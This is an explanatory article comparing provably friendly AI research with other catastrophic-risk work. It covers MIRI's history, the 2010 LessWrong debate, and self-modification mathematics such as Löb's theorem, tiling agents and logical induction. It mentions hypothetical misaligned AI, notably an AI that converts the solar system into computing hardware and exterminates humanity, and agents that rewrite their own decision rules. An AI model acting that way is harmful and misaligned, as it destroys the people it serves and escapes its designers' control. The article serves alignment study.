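# How hard is building provably friendly AI compared with reducing other catastrophic risks?

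## What is provably friendly AI, and why compare it with other risks?

A friendly AI is a hypothetical artificial intelligence, more capable than any human, that reliably acts for human benefit and keeps doing so as it changes itself. A provably friendly AI is one whose aims or safety rests on a mathematical proof, not only on testing. Nobody has built either. Since about 2000 a small group of researchers has argued that building one is the best way to protect humanity's future. Critics, many of whom shared that concern, replied that nobody could say what the proof would involve, and that the same money might reduce risk more if it were spent on protection against asteroids, pandemics or nuclear war.

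The idea comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American AI theorist who co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI) in 2000. The institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. Most researchers now speak of alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue what its designers or users intend. Alignment covers most of what Yudkowsky meant by friendliness.

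### Superintelligence and existential risk

The case for friendly AI begins with superintelligence, an AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good described how one could arise. Once machines are clever enough to improve their own design, each improved machine can find further improvements, and human ability soon falls far behind. Good called this an intelligence explosion. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) described two opposing effects on its speed. Every advance makes AI better at AI research, but the easiest advances come first and later ones are harder. They still expected a fast explosion, partly because they thought software was the bottleneck. By the time someone wrote the right program, there might be enough cheap hardware to run many copies of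 it at high speed. They worried that a superintelligence indifferent to people might divert the energy and materials people need to live.

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted dangers by scope (personal, local or global) and intensity (endurable or terminal). A stolen car is personal and endurable, a genocide is local and terminal, and the thinning of the ozone layer is global but endurable. Bostrom used "existential risk" only for dangers that are both global and terminal. The term now usually means a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential. "Global catastrophic risk" is broader and covers very large worldwide harm whether or not humanity recovers. A pandemic that killed a tenth of the world's people but left the rest able to rebuild would be a global catastrophe but not an existential one.

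The distinction matters for any comparison because a programme that saves millions of lives in ordinary epidemics may barely change the probability of extinction. Bostrom also judged a risk's seriousness by whether people can change its probability by much, and whether work on friendly AI can do so is especially open to doubt.

### What the Singularity Institute set out to do

According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, Yudkowsky founded the institute with Brian and Sabine Atkins on 27 July 2000, and until 2006 it gave its purpose on its tax forms as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". In an early notice, Foresight Institute's *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, Yudkowsky announced a plan to "directly implement the Singularity". The institute would design and teach a "seed AI", a program able to understand and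 rewrite itself, which would grow into the first AI beyond human level. The founders aimed more to build superintelligence than to warn other people about it.

According to MIRI's 2024 strategy update, the institute's original goal was to reach smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, on the assumption that greater intelligence brings greater morality. Yudkowsky came to think this assumption was completely wrong, and the institute turned to what it then called the Friendly AI problem in about 2003. His change of mind must have begun earlier, because in June 2001 *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky 2001) already treated benevolence as something that designers would have to put in on purpose.

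That near-book-length document is the first full statement of the idea. Yudkowsky defined Friendly AI as the production of actions that benefit humans and do not harm them, in AI systems advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals. The definition covers systems at that level and beyond, perhaps far beyond. A design therefore may not rely on obvious safeguards such as limiting the AI's intelligence or giving it false beliefs, because these would fail as the system improved. A cautious designer should also assume that nobody can restrain the AI by force.

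In one example that is still repeated, someone tells an AI to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that was then unproved, and the AI turns the whole solar system into computing hardware, exterminating humanity in the process. Sceptics used stories like this to argue that no short definition of friendliness would be adequate. Yudkowsky drew a more hopeful conclusion. He argued that the story is persuasive only because everyone who hears it recognises the result as unfriendly. People already have a complicated standard for friendliness, and an AI that fully understood it might not need a list of rules.

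Yudkowsky's 2001 definition of friendly AI concerns outward behaviour and does not mention proof. By 2010, Yudkowsky and colleagues were using the term for an AI "with benevolent motivations that are reliably stable under self-improvement". This shift from behaviour to motivation made a proof conceivable, because nobody can prove what will happen in the world, but a program's goals are, at least in principle, in its code.

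### What the proof was meant to cover

Yudkowsky and colleagues illustrated this with Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Inspecting Deep Blue could not establish that it would win, because that also depended on Kasparov. But inspection might show that the program searches the tree of possible moves for winning positions rather than losing ones. Similarly, a proof of friendliness would show what the system is trying to bring about, given the information it has, but not whether it will succeed.

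They wanted certainty about aims in particular because an agent that damages its own goals while rewriting itself may have no wish to repair them, whereas an agent whose tactic fails can correct its picture of the world and try again. A self-improving AI might need to make a million successive changes to its code without a single catastrophic one. If each change carried an independent one-in-a-million chance of corrupting the goals, the chance of at least one corruption would be about 63 percent. Testing can hardly establish a low enough error rate, but they thought proof might, because a computer chip is almost perfectly deterministic and far more predictable than the world outside.

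Yudkowsky had made the same point more precisely on a mailing list in 2005. MIRI's *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* (2013) reproduces the passage. The special advantage of a proof is that, if the axioms are consistent, ten thousand steps are as reliable as ten, because the steps do not add up as independent chances of failure. A proof still does not give certainty, since the axioms themselves might be inconsistent. Yudkowsky's model was the design of computer processors, where no known algorithm could find a correctness proof unaided, but a machine can check one once people have chosen the intermediate results. The hope was that an AI could reason at least as well as a human mathematician and so prove its own rewrites correct.

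In their 2010 paper, Yudkowsky and colleagues argued that an AI free to edit its own goals should choose to keep most goals it might have, provided that it can correctly foresee what a change to itself will do. They compared it to Gandhi, who does not want to kill people and so would refuse a pill that would make him want to. In their view, the designers' task is then to pick, out of an enormous range of possible minds, one that prefers to be friendly from the start, rather than to restrain a machine that wants something else.

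The word "provable" led many readers to expect more than this. MIRI tried to correct them in 2013 by saying that nobody can be completely sure that a formal definition of friendliness captures everything people care about, or that a long proof contains no mistake. Its staff avoided the phrase "provably Friendly" for that reason. MIRI thought that when Yudkowsky spoke of proof, he probably meant proof about an AI's internal structure, not about its behaviour in the physical world. It also didn't expect to verify a whole system, because perhaps only the top layer of control would be simple enough. Yudkowsky's own wording contributed to the misreading. MIRI at first found no case of him using the phrase, but a year later, with a reader's help, it added several similar phrases he had used in 2008, including "provably correct Friendly AI", which he had not explained.

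Ben Goertzel, an AI developer who had held the title of research director at MIRI, had complained of the same vagueness in an October 2010 essay on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. A mathematical proof applies to the real world only under assumptions. Goertzel suggested that a "provably" safe AI might be one whose safety follows from mathematics together with assumptions that some responsible party finds reasonable, and asked whether that party would be most scientists or MIRI itself. MIRI wrote something similar three years later. Goertzel and MIRI disagreed mainly about whether a proof was necessary. MIRI believed that an AI without one would certainly go wrong. Goertzel doubted that a practical system could ever have one, and proposed building modest early systems, studying how they behaved, and developing theory from the experiments.

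### The dispute of 2010

By then, Yudkowsky's blog posts on reasoning, ethics and AI had led to LessWrong, a community blog where many of the institute's supporters gathered. In the summer of 2010, a user called XiXiDu asked there, in *Should I believe what the SIAI claims?* (2010), what the confidence in the institute's claims was based on. XiXiDu could follow the arguments but saw a "castle in the air", with estimates based on other estimates and no peer review or outside examination. Yet people were giving considerable sums. XiXiDu also reported that educated people outside the community thought there were too many open questions to justify neglecting nearer dangers that might also wipe out humanity, though they did not reject the claims outright.

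One supporter who replied, "only upper middle class", had covered more than 3 percent of the institute's operating costs for the year, a sign of how small it was. This donor thought the institute would very likely fail but gave anyway, because no other group seemed to be attempting anything that would solve all the problems at once. Yudkowsky answered that donors should use expected value, multiplying the good each cause would do by the probability that its claims are true, then giving everything to the cause where the next dollar does the most good. "Suspending judgment is not a realistic policy," he wrote. Expected value is a sound rule for donors, but applying it requires the probabilities that XiXiDu was asking to see.

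A second LessWrong user, multifoliaterose, turned the complaint into a definite question. In *Other Existential Risks* (2010), posted on 17 August, this author took the institute's mission statement and Yudkowsky's writings and drew out two claims:

- For an organisation with the institute's resources, the best way to prevent a global existential catastrophe is to promote research on friendly AI, work against unsafe AI and encourage rational thought.
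- For donors, giving to the institute is the most cost-effective way to reduce existential risk.

The claims are separate, since friendly AI could be the right cause even if this institute shouldn't receive the money. The post deals with the first claim, leaving out the part about rational thought. According to the post, only a quantitative comparison between the effects of work on AI and work on other existential risks could support that claim. As far as multifoliaterose knew, the institute had never published one.

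Supporters had also offered shorter arguments. Two were that a friendly AI would sharply reduce every other risk, and that AI risk received unusually little attention, but neither seemed to multifoliaterose enough to settle the matter. Another was that humanity must build a friendly AI sooner or later to survive, so it may as well begin. multifoliaterose saw some merit in this, but thought such research might cause humanity to miss the chance to prevent catastrophes in the short term. Vladimir_Nesov, the LessWrong user who defended the argument, thought the benefits outweighed this drawback, while multifoliaterose thought the opposite. Supporters also argued that nuclear war or resource shortages would probably not kill everyone, but multifoliaterose replied that an event can be existential without doing so if it permanently closes off a very good future.

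On the argument from timing, however, multifoliaterose made a large concession. Yudkowsky had predicted superintelligence within one to ten decades, probably towards the lower end. If that was right, multifoliaterose wrote, then the first claim was true, but nobody had given good reasons for the forecast. Carl Shulman, a co-author of the 2010 paper, gave some in the comments: the time left until 2100 was one and a half times as long as the whole history of AI research, computing hardware was improving predictably, and brain imaging was getting better fast. The forecast looks far less eccentric now than it did then. But multifoliaterose conceded too much. A near date for superintelligence makes the danger more pressing, but it doesn't show that research on friendly AI would reduce that danger, or by how much. Having little time might even count against a programme that needs decades of mathematics.

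*Other Existential Risks* concluded that the institute could credibly make its first claim, but not with confidence, and that nobody had enough information to rank the risks. *Existential Risk and Public Relations*, a companion post by the same author, was harsher. It argued that Yudkowsky's more grandiose statements put people off the whole subject, so a donation to the institute might increase existential risk.

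On 1 November 2010, XiXiDu followed up with *What I would like the SIAI to publish*, which asked for the institute's probabilities, the reasoning behind them, and a summary comparing AI with other existential risks. One model for this was an assessment of asteroid deflection by the economists Tyler Cowen and Alex Tabarrok. A commenter replied that the only probabilities available came from human intuition, and that breaking the problem into smaller parts would only produce more order-of-magnitude guesses. XiXiDu was willing to accept a formula with blanks for readers to fill in instead of defensible numbers. Goertzel predicted in the same thread that an honest version would give a range too wide to support either alarm or complacency. The institute did not claim to have settled the matter. In their 2010 paper, Yudkowsky and colleagues invited others to send cost-benefit analyses of ways to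 reduce AI risk.

In a note added at the top of *Other Existential Risks* on 24 February 2014, multifoliaterose wrote that the institute, by then called MIRI, had "evolved substantially" and that the criticisms no longer applied to it. The note concerns only the institute. It contains no estimate of what friendly AI research achieves and no comparison with anything else, so the post's question was still unanswered.

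It has since moved well beyond one website. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, with hundreds of scientists and public figures, signed a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. "Alongside" avoids any ranking, and a funder with a fixed budget cannot avoid one. To make it, the funder needs answers to three separate questions:

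- How hard is the work? That depends on what a proof of friendliness would require and how close anyone has come to one.
- What does a unit of money buy? A very hard problem can still be the best purchase if the stakes are high enough and few others are paying, and an easy one can be a poor purchase if it already has plenty of funds.
- Would success also deal with the other risks? If so, part of the benefit of preventing pandemics and wars belongs on friendly AI's side of the account, though only for those that have not already happened by the time it arrives.

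## What would have to be proved?

How hard the work is depends first on what the theorem would say. Informally, it might say that this program pursues what is good for people, and so will every program it turns itself into. Mathematicians could not begin to prove that sentence, because hardly any of it has a formal meaning. "What is good for people" needs either a definition or a procedure for finding out. "So will every program it turns itself into" requires a way for a program to reason about programs more capable than itself. A proof would also have to account for two facts that the standard theory of rational choice ignores: the program runs on a computer inside the world it is trying to affect, and it never has time to work out everything that follows from what it knows.

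### Stating what people value

In their 2010 paper, Yudkowsky and colleagues argued that human values are extremely complicated and that people cannot see this complexity by looking inward. A list of rules that sounded good to the people who wrote it would therefore leave things out, and a powerful AI could sacrifice whatever was missing. Designers could not count on the AI to fill the gaps as a person would, because artificial agents would not share our evolutionary history, as the *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* (2014) points out. Yudkowsky and colleagues suggested an AI that learns what people value by watching them, asking them questions or even scanning their brains.

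An AI that learned today's values perfectly might still do harm by freezing them. Yudkowsky and colleagues observed that a machine built around the explicit values of 1800 might now be fighting to bring back slavery. They saw the changes since then as progress and expected more, but thought most random changes to values would be worse than none. Designers therefore need a rule that distinguishes improvements from other changes. Yudkowsky and colleagues sketched one in which the AI does what people would tell it to do if they knew everything it knows, could weigh as many moral arguments as it can, and could reflect on and modify themselves as it does.

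Yudkowsky had named this idea coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, in a 2004 essay. "Extrapolated" refers to what people would want after learning more and reflecting longer. "Coherent" means that the AI acts where those wishes agree and holds back where they conflict. MIRI's *2013 in Review* traces the idea's long philosophical ancestry through John Rawls, John Harsanyi, Peter Railton and Connie Rosati. Rawls described reflective equilibrium, in which people adjust their general principles and their judgements of particular cases until the two fit. Railton held that what is good for someone is what a fully informed version of that person would want the actual person to want. Rosati doubted that anyone could be fully informed in this way, because the character that lets someone appreciate one kind of life may prevent them from appreciating another.

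CEV has large gaps as a specification, the formal statement against which a proof is made. Somebody would have to say which mathematical object represents a person, so that "what she would want" has a definite answer. People may reach different conclusions if they meet the same facts and arguments in a different order, so somebody would also have to fix the order or show that it doesn't matter. Combining different people's wishes is hard too. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no method of turning individual rankings of three or more options into a group ranking can satisfy even a short list of reasonable conditions. MIRI acknowledged that its publications before 2013, including the CEV essay, described no problem as precisely as its newer papers did, and that the problems in the newer papers also needed more formal work.

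Even narrow aims, which look easier to write down, can involve claims about the physical world. A designer might ask for the proof of one mathematical conjecture and a guarantee that the system stays on its own machine. That guarantee needs a mathematical description of how the program's actions affect the physical world. Such a limited system would also do nothing to stop somebody else from building a dangerous one, which was a large part of the reason for wanting a friendly AI.

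Most of the mathematics that followed uses a letter such as G or u for the goal without specifying what the goal is. The theorems are about whether the goal persists, so they would hold equally well for an AI with a terrible goal.

### Why proof rather than rules of thumb

Yudkowsky argues for proof because small risks accumulate over many changes. If each of n changes independently has a probability p of corrupting the AI's goals, the goals survive with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−pn) when p is small.

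| Chance of corruption per change | Number of changes | Chance that the goals survive |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 1 million | 37% |
| 1 in a million | 1 billion | practically zero |
| 1 in a billion | 1 billion | 37% |
| 1 in 100 billion | 1 billion | 99% |

Testing cannot easily establish the failure rate in the last row. After N tests without a failure, we can be 95 percent confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/N. Supporting a rate of one in 100 billion would take about 300 billion tests without a failure, and the result would hold only for situations like those tested. In a post announcing a 2013 draft paper, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, Yudkowsky concluded that average performance on test problems is an unsuitable way to judge changes that could be catastrophic, such as changes to the code that represents or interprets an AI's goals.

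Yudkowsky argued in 2005 that, with proof, the risk lies in the axioms and not in the number of steps. If there is a 1 percent chance that something is wrong with the axioms or the program that checks the proofs, the goals have a 99 percent chance of surviving a million changes or a billion, because every change relies on the same axioms and the same program.

How much this supports proof depends on the word "independently", and there are several ways for it to be wrong.

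The error rate might fall as the system improves. If the chance of corruption is 1 percent at the first change, 0.1 percent at the second, 0.01 percent at the third and so on, the total chance stays below 1.2 percent. Even a much slower decline helps. If the chances are 1 percent, 1/2 percent, 1/3 percent and so on, the goals survive a billion changes about 81 percent of the time. But the system has to get better at checking changes at least as fast as the changes get harder to check.

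Errors can also share causes. If the same kind of edit has gone through safely a thousand times, the next one is probably safe too, and the formula overstates the danger. When errors are independent, that can help the designers. If three independent reviewers each miss one bad change in 10,000, only one in a trillion would get past all three. Three copies of one AI would not be independent, since they would tend to miss the same bad changes.

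The formula also treats every corruption as permanent. As long as people can compare versions and restore an old one, an error does lasting damage only if nobody catches it in time. Yudkowsky was worried about a later stage, when the AI changes faster than anyone can follow.

Statisticians can also bound the chance that a fluctuating quantity ever crosses a danger line, without assuming the steps are independent, provided that on average no step moves it closer to the line. Applying this to AI would require a measurable quantity that tracks how close an AI's goals are to failing, and nobody has found one.

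The argument shows that a fixed, independent error rate is intolerable over a very large number of changes, but it does not show that only a proof can avoid such a rate. Yudkowsky drew a similarly modest conclusion in the 2013 post, that something like mathematical reasoning may be appropriate for certain kinds of self-modification at some stages of development.

### The Gödel machine

In 2003 the German computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a design for a machine that rewrites itself only when it has a proof to justify the change. He named it after the logician Kurt Gödel. The machine has two parts that run side by side. One interacts with the world using whatever method its designers supplied. The other searches for proofs, starting from axioms that describe the machine's hardware, code, environment and utility, which is the quantity it should maximise.

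The machine searches for a proof that switching to some new program now would yield more expected utility than carrying on, and switches when it finds one. Carrying on includes continuing to search and perhaps finding a better program later, so the machine passes over a small improvement if it can prove that waiting is worth more. Given the axioms, each switch is optimal in this sense. The machine can rewrite any part of itself, including the proof searcher.

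Yudkowsky and colleagues cited Gödel machines in 2010 as theoretical toy systems that researchers might extend step by step into less idealised settings. They are toys because their guarantee is conditional and the design sets no limit on how long the search for a proof may take. An excellent change may also have no proof that the machine can find. The axioms about the environment are another weak point. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) argues that any agent reasoning about its surroundings has to start from assumed probabilities, which are somewhat arbitrary, so its proofs about the outside world are no more reliable than statistical estimates. The extra certainty of proof applies to what happens inside the computer.

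Even there, a difficulty arises when a machine considers replacing its proof searcher, because it has to judge proofs that the replacement has not yet found.

### Löb's theorem

The natural way to judge such proofs is to assume that anything the replacement proves from the same axioms is true. The logician Martin Löb published a theorem in 1955 showing that a consistent system cannot, in general, prove this about itself.

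Let T be a formal theory strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, and write □A for "T proves A". Löb's theorem states:

*If T proves "□A → A", then T proves A.*

For a theory T, the sentence □A → A means that if A has a proof in T, then A is true. By Löb's theorem, T contains this sentence only when it can already prove A, though one would expect a sound theory to contain it for every A. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) puts this as a proof system being unable to trust itself "except when it already knows the answer".

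The proof needs three facts about T, all of which T can use in reasoning about itself. When T proves something, T also proves that it has a proof. T can combine a proof of "A implies B" with a proof of A to get B. And T knows that whatever is provable is provably provable. Then:

1. Suppose T proves □A → A.
2. Gödel's technique for building self-referring sentences supplies a sentence S that T proves equivalent to "if T proves S, then A", or □S → A.
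3. If T proved S, it would prove □S → A, and it would also prove □S, so it would prove A. T can carry out this reasoning itself, which means that T proves □S → □A.
4. Putting this together with step 1, T proves □S → A.
5. That is exactly what S says, so T proves S.
6. Since T proves S, it also proves □S, and step 4 then gives A.

If A is a plain falsehood such as 0 = 1, the theorem becomes Gödel's second incompleteness theorem: a theory that proves its own consistency is inconsistent.

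Yudkowsky and the mathematician Marcello Herreshoff applied this to self-modifying AI in their 2013 draft, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. They called an agent "tiling" if it approves building successors much like itself, so that the design repeats like tiles on a floor. In the simplest version, an agent takes an action only after proving in T that the action achieves its goal G. The agent is considering whether to build a successor with the same goal, axioms and rule.

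By reading its successor's code, the agent can prove that the successor will perform an action b only after finding a proof in T that b achieves G. To approve the successor, the agent must also prove that every b the successor performs achieves G. For this it needs Löb's sentence, "if T proves that b achieves G, then b achieves G". T can prove that sentence only for actions it can already prove achieve G, so the agent would have to vet each of its successor's possible actions in advance. Suppose the sentence were instead added as an axiom for every action, and also covered proofs that use the new axiom. By Löb's theorem, the enlarged theory would then prove that every action achieves G, including harmful ones, so every action would pass the test.

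This doesn't make the successor unsafe. A person who assumes that T is sound can conclude that the successor will behave well, but T doesn't contain that assumption.

Requiring an agent to vet its successor's every action in advance would defeat the purpose of building a successor cleverer than itself. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff therefore proposed the Vingean principle, which requires that an agent be able to approve a successor from general facts about how the successor thinks, without predicting what it will do. They named it after the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, who had remarked on how hard it is to write characters more intelligent than their author. An agent could avoid the obstacle by building only successors whose code is simple enough to check in detail, as software verification tools do, but it would then be limited to successors it can understand.

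### Partial ways round

An obvious repair is to give the successor weaker axioms. A theory can prove that a weaker theory is sound without contradicting Löb's theorem, so an agent can approve a successor that uses a weaker theory, and that successor can do the same. However, each generation loses some reasoning power, and a finite series of theories eventually runs out. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also described an "infinite waterfall", which arranges the theories so that there is always another one below.

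A second repair, Benja Fallenstein's "parametric polymorphism", came from MIRI's April 2013 workshop, and MIRI counted it among the three problems that saw the most progress there. All the agents share one theory with an additional symbol, κ, which stands for an unspecified whole number. When a successor proves something about κ, its predecessor may accept the same thing about κ − 1. This small loss is enough to block Löb's argument, and every generation can follow the same rule because κ has no specified value. However, the resulting guarantee covers only κ steps rather than all of time.

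*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) instead limits what the successor may do. If the new agent can only think while the old one still takes the actions, the old one can consider each conclusion as it arrives rather than endorse all future judgements at once. This kind of trust is much easier to formalise. For a self-modifying machine, it could mean being unable to change some of its own source code. Restricting the environment can also help. Soares (2014), in *Tiling agents in causal graphs*, showed that certain proof-based agents can approve successors like themselves if their world has a particular, well-behaved causal structure.

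Logicians can also change the rules of belief from which Löb's theorem follows. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief, which underlie most models of agents in game theory, computer science and philosophy, become inconsistent once agents can form sentences about their own beliefs. It offers two replacement logics that avoid this and still describe knowledge and belief in a recognisably human way. So the obstacle affects more than one proposed AI design, and logicians can avoid it if they give up an assumption they used to consider harmless.

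A more radical suggestion is to give up certainty. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* considers a hypothetical "heuristic estimator", a procedure that takes in arguments about a quantity and returns a best guess, which later arguments can overturn. Given the information that a good argument for some claim exists, the estimator could raise its estimate without having the argument itself, and Löb's theorem does not seem to forbid this. For instance, it might estimate that the standard axioms of set theory are consistent, then revise that estimate if a contradiction turned up. The estimator seems to avoid the limits set by Löb's theorem because its conclusions can be revised, but this also means they are not proofs.

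Yudkowsky and Herreshoff say in their abstract that they show technical methods can avoid the obstacle, but that they only partly address the underlying puzzles. A theorem stays proved when new information arrives, but a probability can fall, so an agent that reasons in probabilities and approved its successor yesterday might have reason to disapprove today. They extended their results to worlds that are partly unknown but deterministic, and had only what they called a "very crude" extension to worlds involving chance. How an agent that reasons in probabilities should decide whether to modify itself remained an open question.

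### An agent inside the world

That question is part of a wider difficulty. Traditional models place a decision-maker outside its environment, like someone playing a video game. The player can't be damaged by the game, can in principle hold a complete model of it, and doesn't need to think about what players are made of. An AI has none of these advantages. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) surveys the problems that arise when an agent is part of the world. The agent's model of the world has to fit inside the world, and the agent must reason about itself as part of that world.

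AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal learner with unlimited computing power, illustrates a problem that the outside view can cause. AIXI considers every computable explanation of what it observes, but none of them includes AIXI itself, which isn't computable. It therefore cannot properly represent the possibility that an anvil falling on its computer would end its existence. In the discussion under *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, Yudkowsky listed this "anvil problem" among the faults that people could state clearly only because somebody had written AIXI down.

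An agent that is part of the world can be predicted by others, and this also affects whether it remains stable. In Newcomb's problem, a very accurate predictor puts a million dollars in a closed box only if it expects the player to leave behind a second box containing a thousand dollars. Causal decision theory tells an agent to consider only what its choice causes. The closed box is already full or empty when the agent chooses, so it takes both boxes and usually leaves with a thousand dollars. An agent that foresaw this would do better to rewrite itself, before the prediction is made, into one that takes only the closed box. The rewrite can change how the agent makes decisions without changing its goal, and a proof about the original program would then no longer describe the one running.

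Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, looked for a decision theory without this defect. They started from updateless decision theory, which the computer engineer Wei Dai proposed in 2009. Under this theory, an agent does what it would have wanted to commit itself to before learning which situation it is in. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads it asks the agent for $10, and on tails it pays the agent $100 if the agent would have paid on heads. Under most theories, an agent that sees heads should keep its money. An updateless agent pays, because the policy of paying is worth $45 on average (half of $100 minus half of $10). It already follows the commitments it would have wanted to make, so it has no need to rewrite its code to enforce them.

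Demski and colleagues sketched three theorems to this effect, each more realistic than the one before. In the simplest, the agent chooses its responses to all possible situations at once. Any plan that involves self-modification has an alternative that produces the same outward behaviour without it. If rewards depend only on outward behaviour, the two plans are worth the same, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. The proof takes three lines, but it has little to do with trust, because an agent that has worked out every response in advance never needs to rely on a later version of itself.

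Their next agent decides one situation at a time, which is closer to how a real system would work, but it can fail to coordinate with itself. They describe an agent that must press a red or a green button twice and forgets its first choice in between. It earns $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing otherwise. If it expects to press red the other time, it will press red this time too. A version that made all its decisions together would press green both times, so the agent would gain from becoming that version. The second theorem assumes that such cases do not occur, which Demski and colleagues themselves called a "bold and unjustifiable assumption".

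In the third version, the agent doesn't know what it will do later, only that it will follow its usual decision rule. This satisfies the Vingean principle as literally stated, but it requires restrictions on self-modification that Demski and colleagues called severe. Each modification may change the agent's response to only one situation and may not trigger further modifications. The agent also has to know how good its future choice will be before knowing what the choice is, which they compared to knowing the value of your next chess move before you have found it.

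The conclusion is also limited, because all three theorems show only that the agent does not *strictly prefer* to modify itself. It might still be indifferent and do so for no particular reason, and the theorems do not cover accidental modifications. They rule out one motive for change but do not show that the agent's goals will last.

### Uncertainty about mathematics

The remaining requirement, as the chess comparison suggests, is a way to handle uncertainty about what follows from things a reasoner already knows. Ordinary probability theory describes uncertainty about facts, such as whether it will rain, but it assumes that a reasoner knows every logical consequence of its beliefs, which no real reasoner does. For example, the trillion-trillionth decimal digit of pi is fixed, but someone without time to compute it can sensibly give each possible digit a probability of one in ten. An AI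 judging a successor is in the same position, because the successor's behaviour follows from its code and surroundings but would take too long to work out. MIRI called this logical uncertainty, though Demski and colleagues prefer "computational uncertainty".

The usual defence of the laws of probability is that anyone who breaks them can be persuaded to accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money. This assumes a bookmaker who sees every logical consequence at once, and no reasoner with limited time is safe from one. *Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues at MIRI, weakens the test. It uses an imaginary market in mathematical statements, where a share in a statement pays one dollar if the statement is true and the share's price serves as the statement's probability. Prices may change every day as the reasoner thinks for longer. A logical inductor is a reasoner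 whose prices no efficient trading strategy can exploit. A strategy is efficient if its computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days, and it exploits the prices if it makes unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

"Logical Induction" proves that logical inductors exist by giving an algorithm for one, and it derives a long list of good properties from the single condition that defines them. An inductor's probabilities converge over time, and in the limit they obey the ordinary laws of probability. If a fast program can generate a series of provable statements, the inductor learns to give them high probabilities about as quickly as the program lists them, even when the proofs would take far longer to find. It also comes to have accurate beliefs about its own beliefs and, roughly speaking, to trust its future judgement. If it is told that it will later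 give a statement a high probability, it tends to give it a high probability now. Löb's theorem does not rule this out, because the trust concerns probabilities and not proofs.

The algorithm is useless in practice because it runs an ever-growing collection of possible traders and finds prices that none of them can exploit indefinitely, which takes far more computing time than is feasible. Most of the guarantees also concern the long run. The inductor will eventually stop making a given kind of exploitable mistake, but the theorems don't establish when, and a system might make an irreversible choice before then.

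A logical inductor has beliefs but doesn't choose actions, and adding a way to choose them has proved awkward. Demski and colleagues explain that an updateless agent is supposed to act on the commitments it would have made at the start, but a logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything because it has done little computation by then, so acting on them would be foolish. In 2023, Demski and Martín Soto worked out a version of updateless decision theory for this setting, but it was not very good and produced no tiling theorem. The 2025 paper proposes further conditions that might be enough. If the conjecture is right, the results should, according to the paper, be more realistic but still "woefully unrealistic".

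### Idealised agents and learned systems

All of these theorems concern mathematically defined agents with an explicit goal, a known rule for choosing actions, and either a fixed set of axioms or a well-behaved set of probabilities. Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, whose behaviour comes from billions of numbers adjusted during training. No line of their code states a goal, so researchers have to infer what such a system is trying to do, if anything, from its behaviour and internal workings. Researchers cannot apply a tiling theorem to such a system until they show that it behaves enough like the agent in the theorem, which may be harder than proving the theorem.

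The Löbian obstacle affects systems that accept a change only after a formal proof. Neural networks don't work that way, and training changes a network's weights without requiring the network to accept the change. A system that accepts changes without proof avoids the obstacle, but it also lacks the guarantee that a proof would give. The arithmetic of accumulating errors applies more widely, to any long chain of AI systems that help design their successors, though the same doubts about independence remain.

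Demski and colleagues also point out that an agent cannot learn from experience whether a permanent change to itself was a good idea, because the consequences continue indefinitely and it will only ever have seen some of them. They think even the most realistic theorems will have to restrict self-modification for this reason. Their definition of trust also covers people. A person trusts an AI if the person would not want to change its decisions given the chance. They suggest that this kind of trust may matter even more than an AI's trust in its successors, but add that such theorems are still far from offering much practical advice.

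When the tiling paper appeared, people already disagreed about whether work on ideal agents would ever apply to real ones. One commenter under *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* wrote that there were so many possible models of a self-improving AI that studying any one of them was very unlikely to matter. The commenter argued that one might as well use the Chinese economy as a model, since it also improves itself, or a chess program that adjusts its own scoring. Yudkowsky replied that a paper on an economy that could build another economy while preserving its basic prices would also be interesting progress. He wanted some precise model whose failures people could then name.

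In the post, Yudkowsky had conceded that the paper's content was "very far off from how a realistic AI would work", and defended it with another comparison to chess. Anyone who knows the rules can describe a perfect player with unlimited computing power, which follows every possible line of play to the end. Deep Blue worked very differently, but he argued that a person who couldn't give that description would be too confused about chess to build it. Yudkowsky admitted that self-modifying AI might not be analogous. One important difference is that the rules of chess define winning exactly, whereas the tiling theorems assume a goal that someone else has yet to write down.

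## Would a proof be enough to trust the system?

Holden Karnofsky (2012), then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued on LessWrong that switching on a powerful AI would probably end in disaster even if somebody had written its goal down and a team had proved the AI would pursue it. He imagined that the Singularity Institute had built an enormously powerful AI and had a formal argument for its friendliness. The institute believed the argument was airtight, and 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked it. Karnofsky still saw a more than 90 percent chance that switching the AI on would lead to an outcome as bad as an unfriendly AI would bring.

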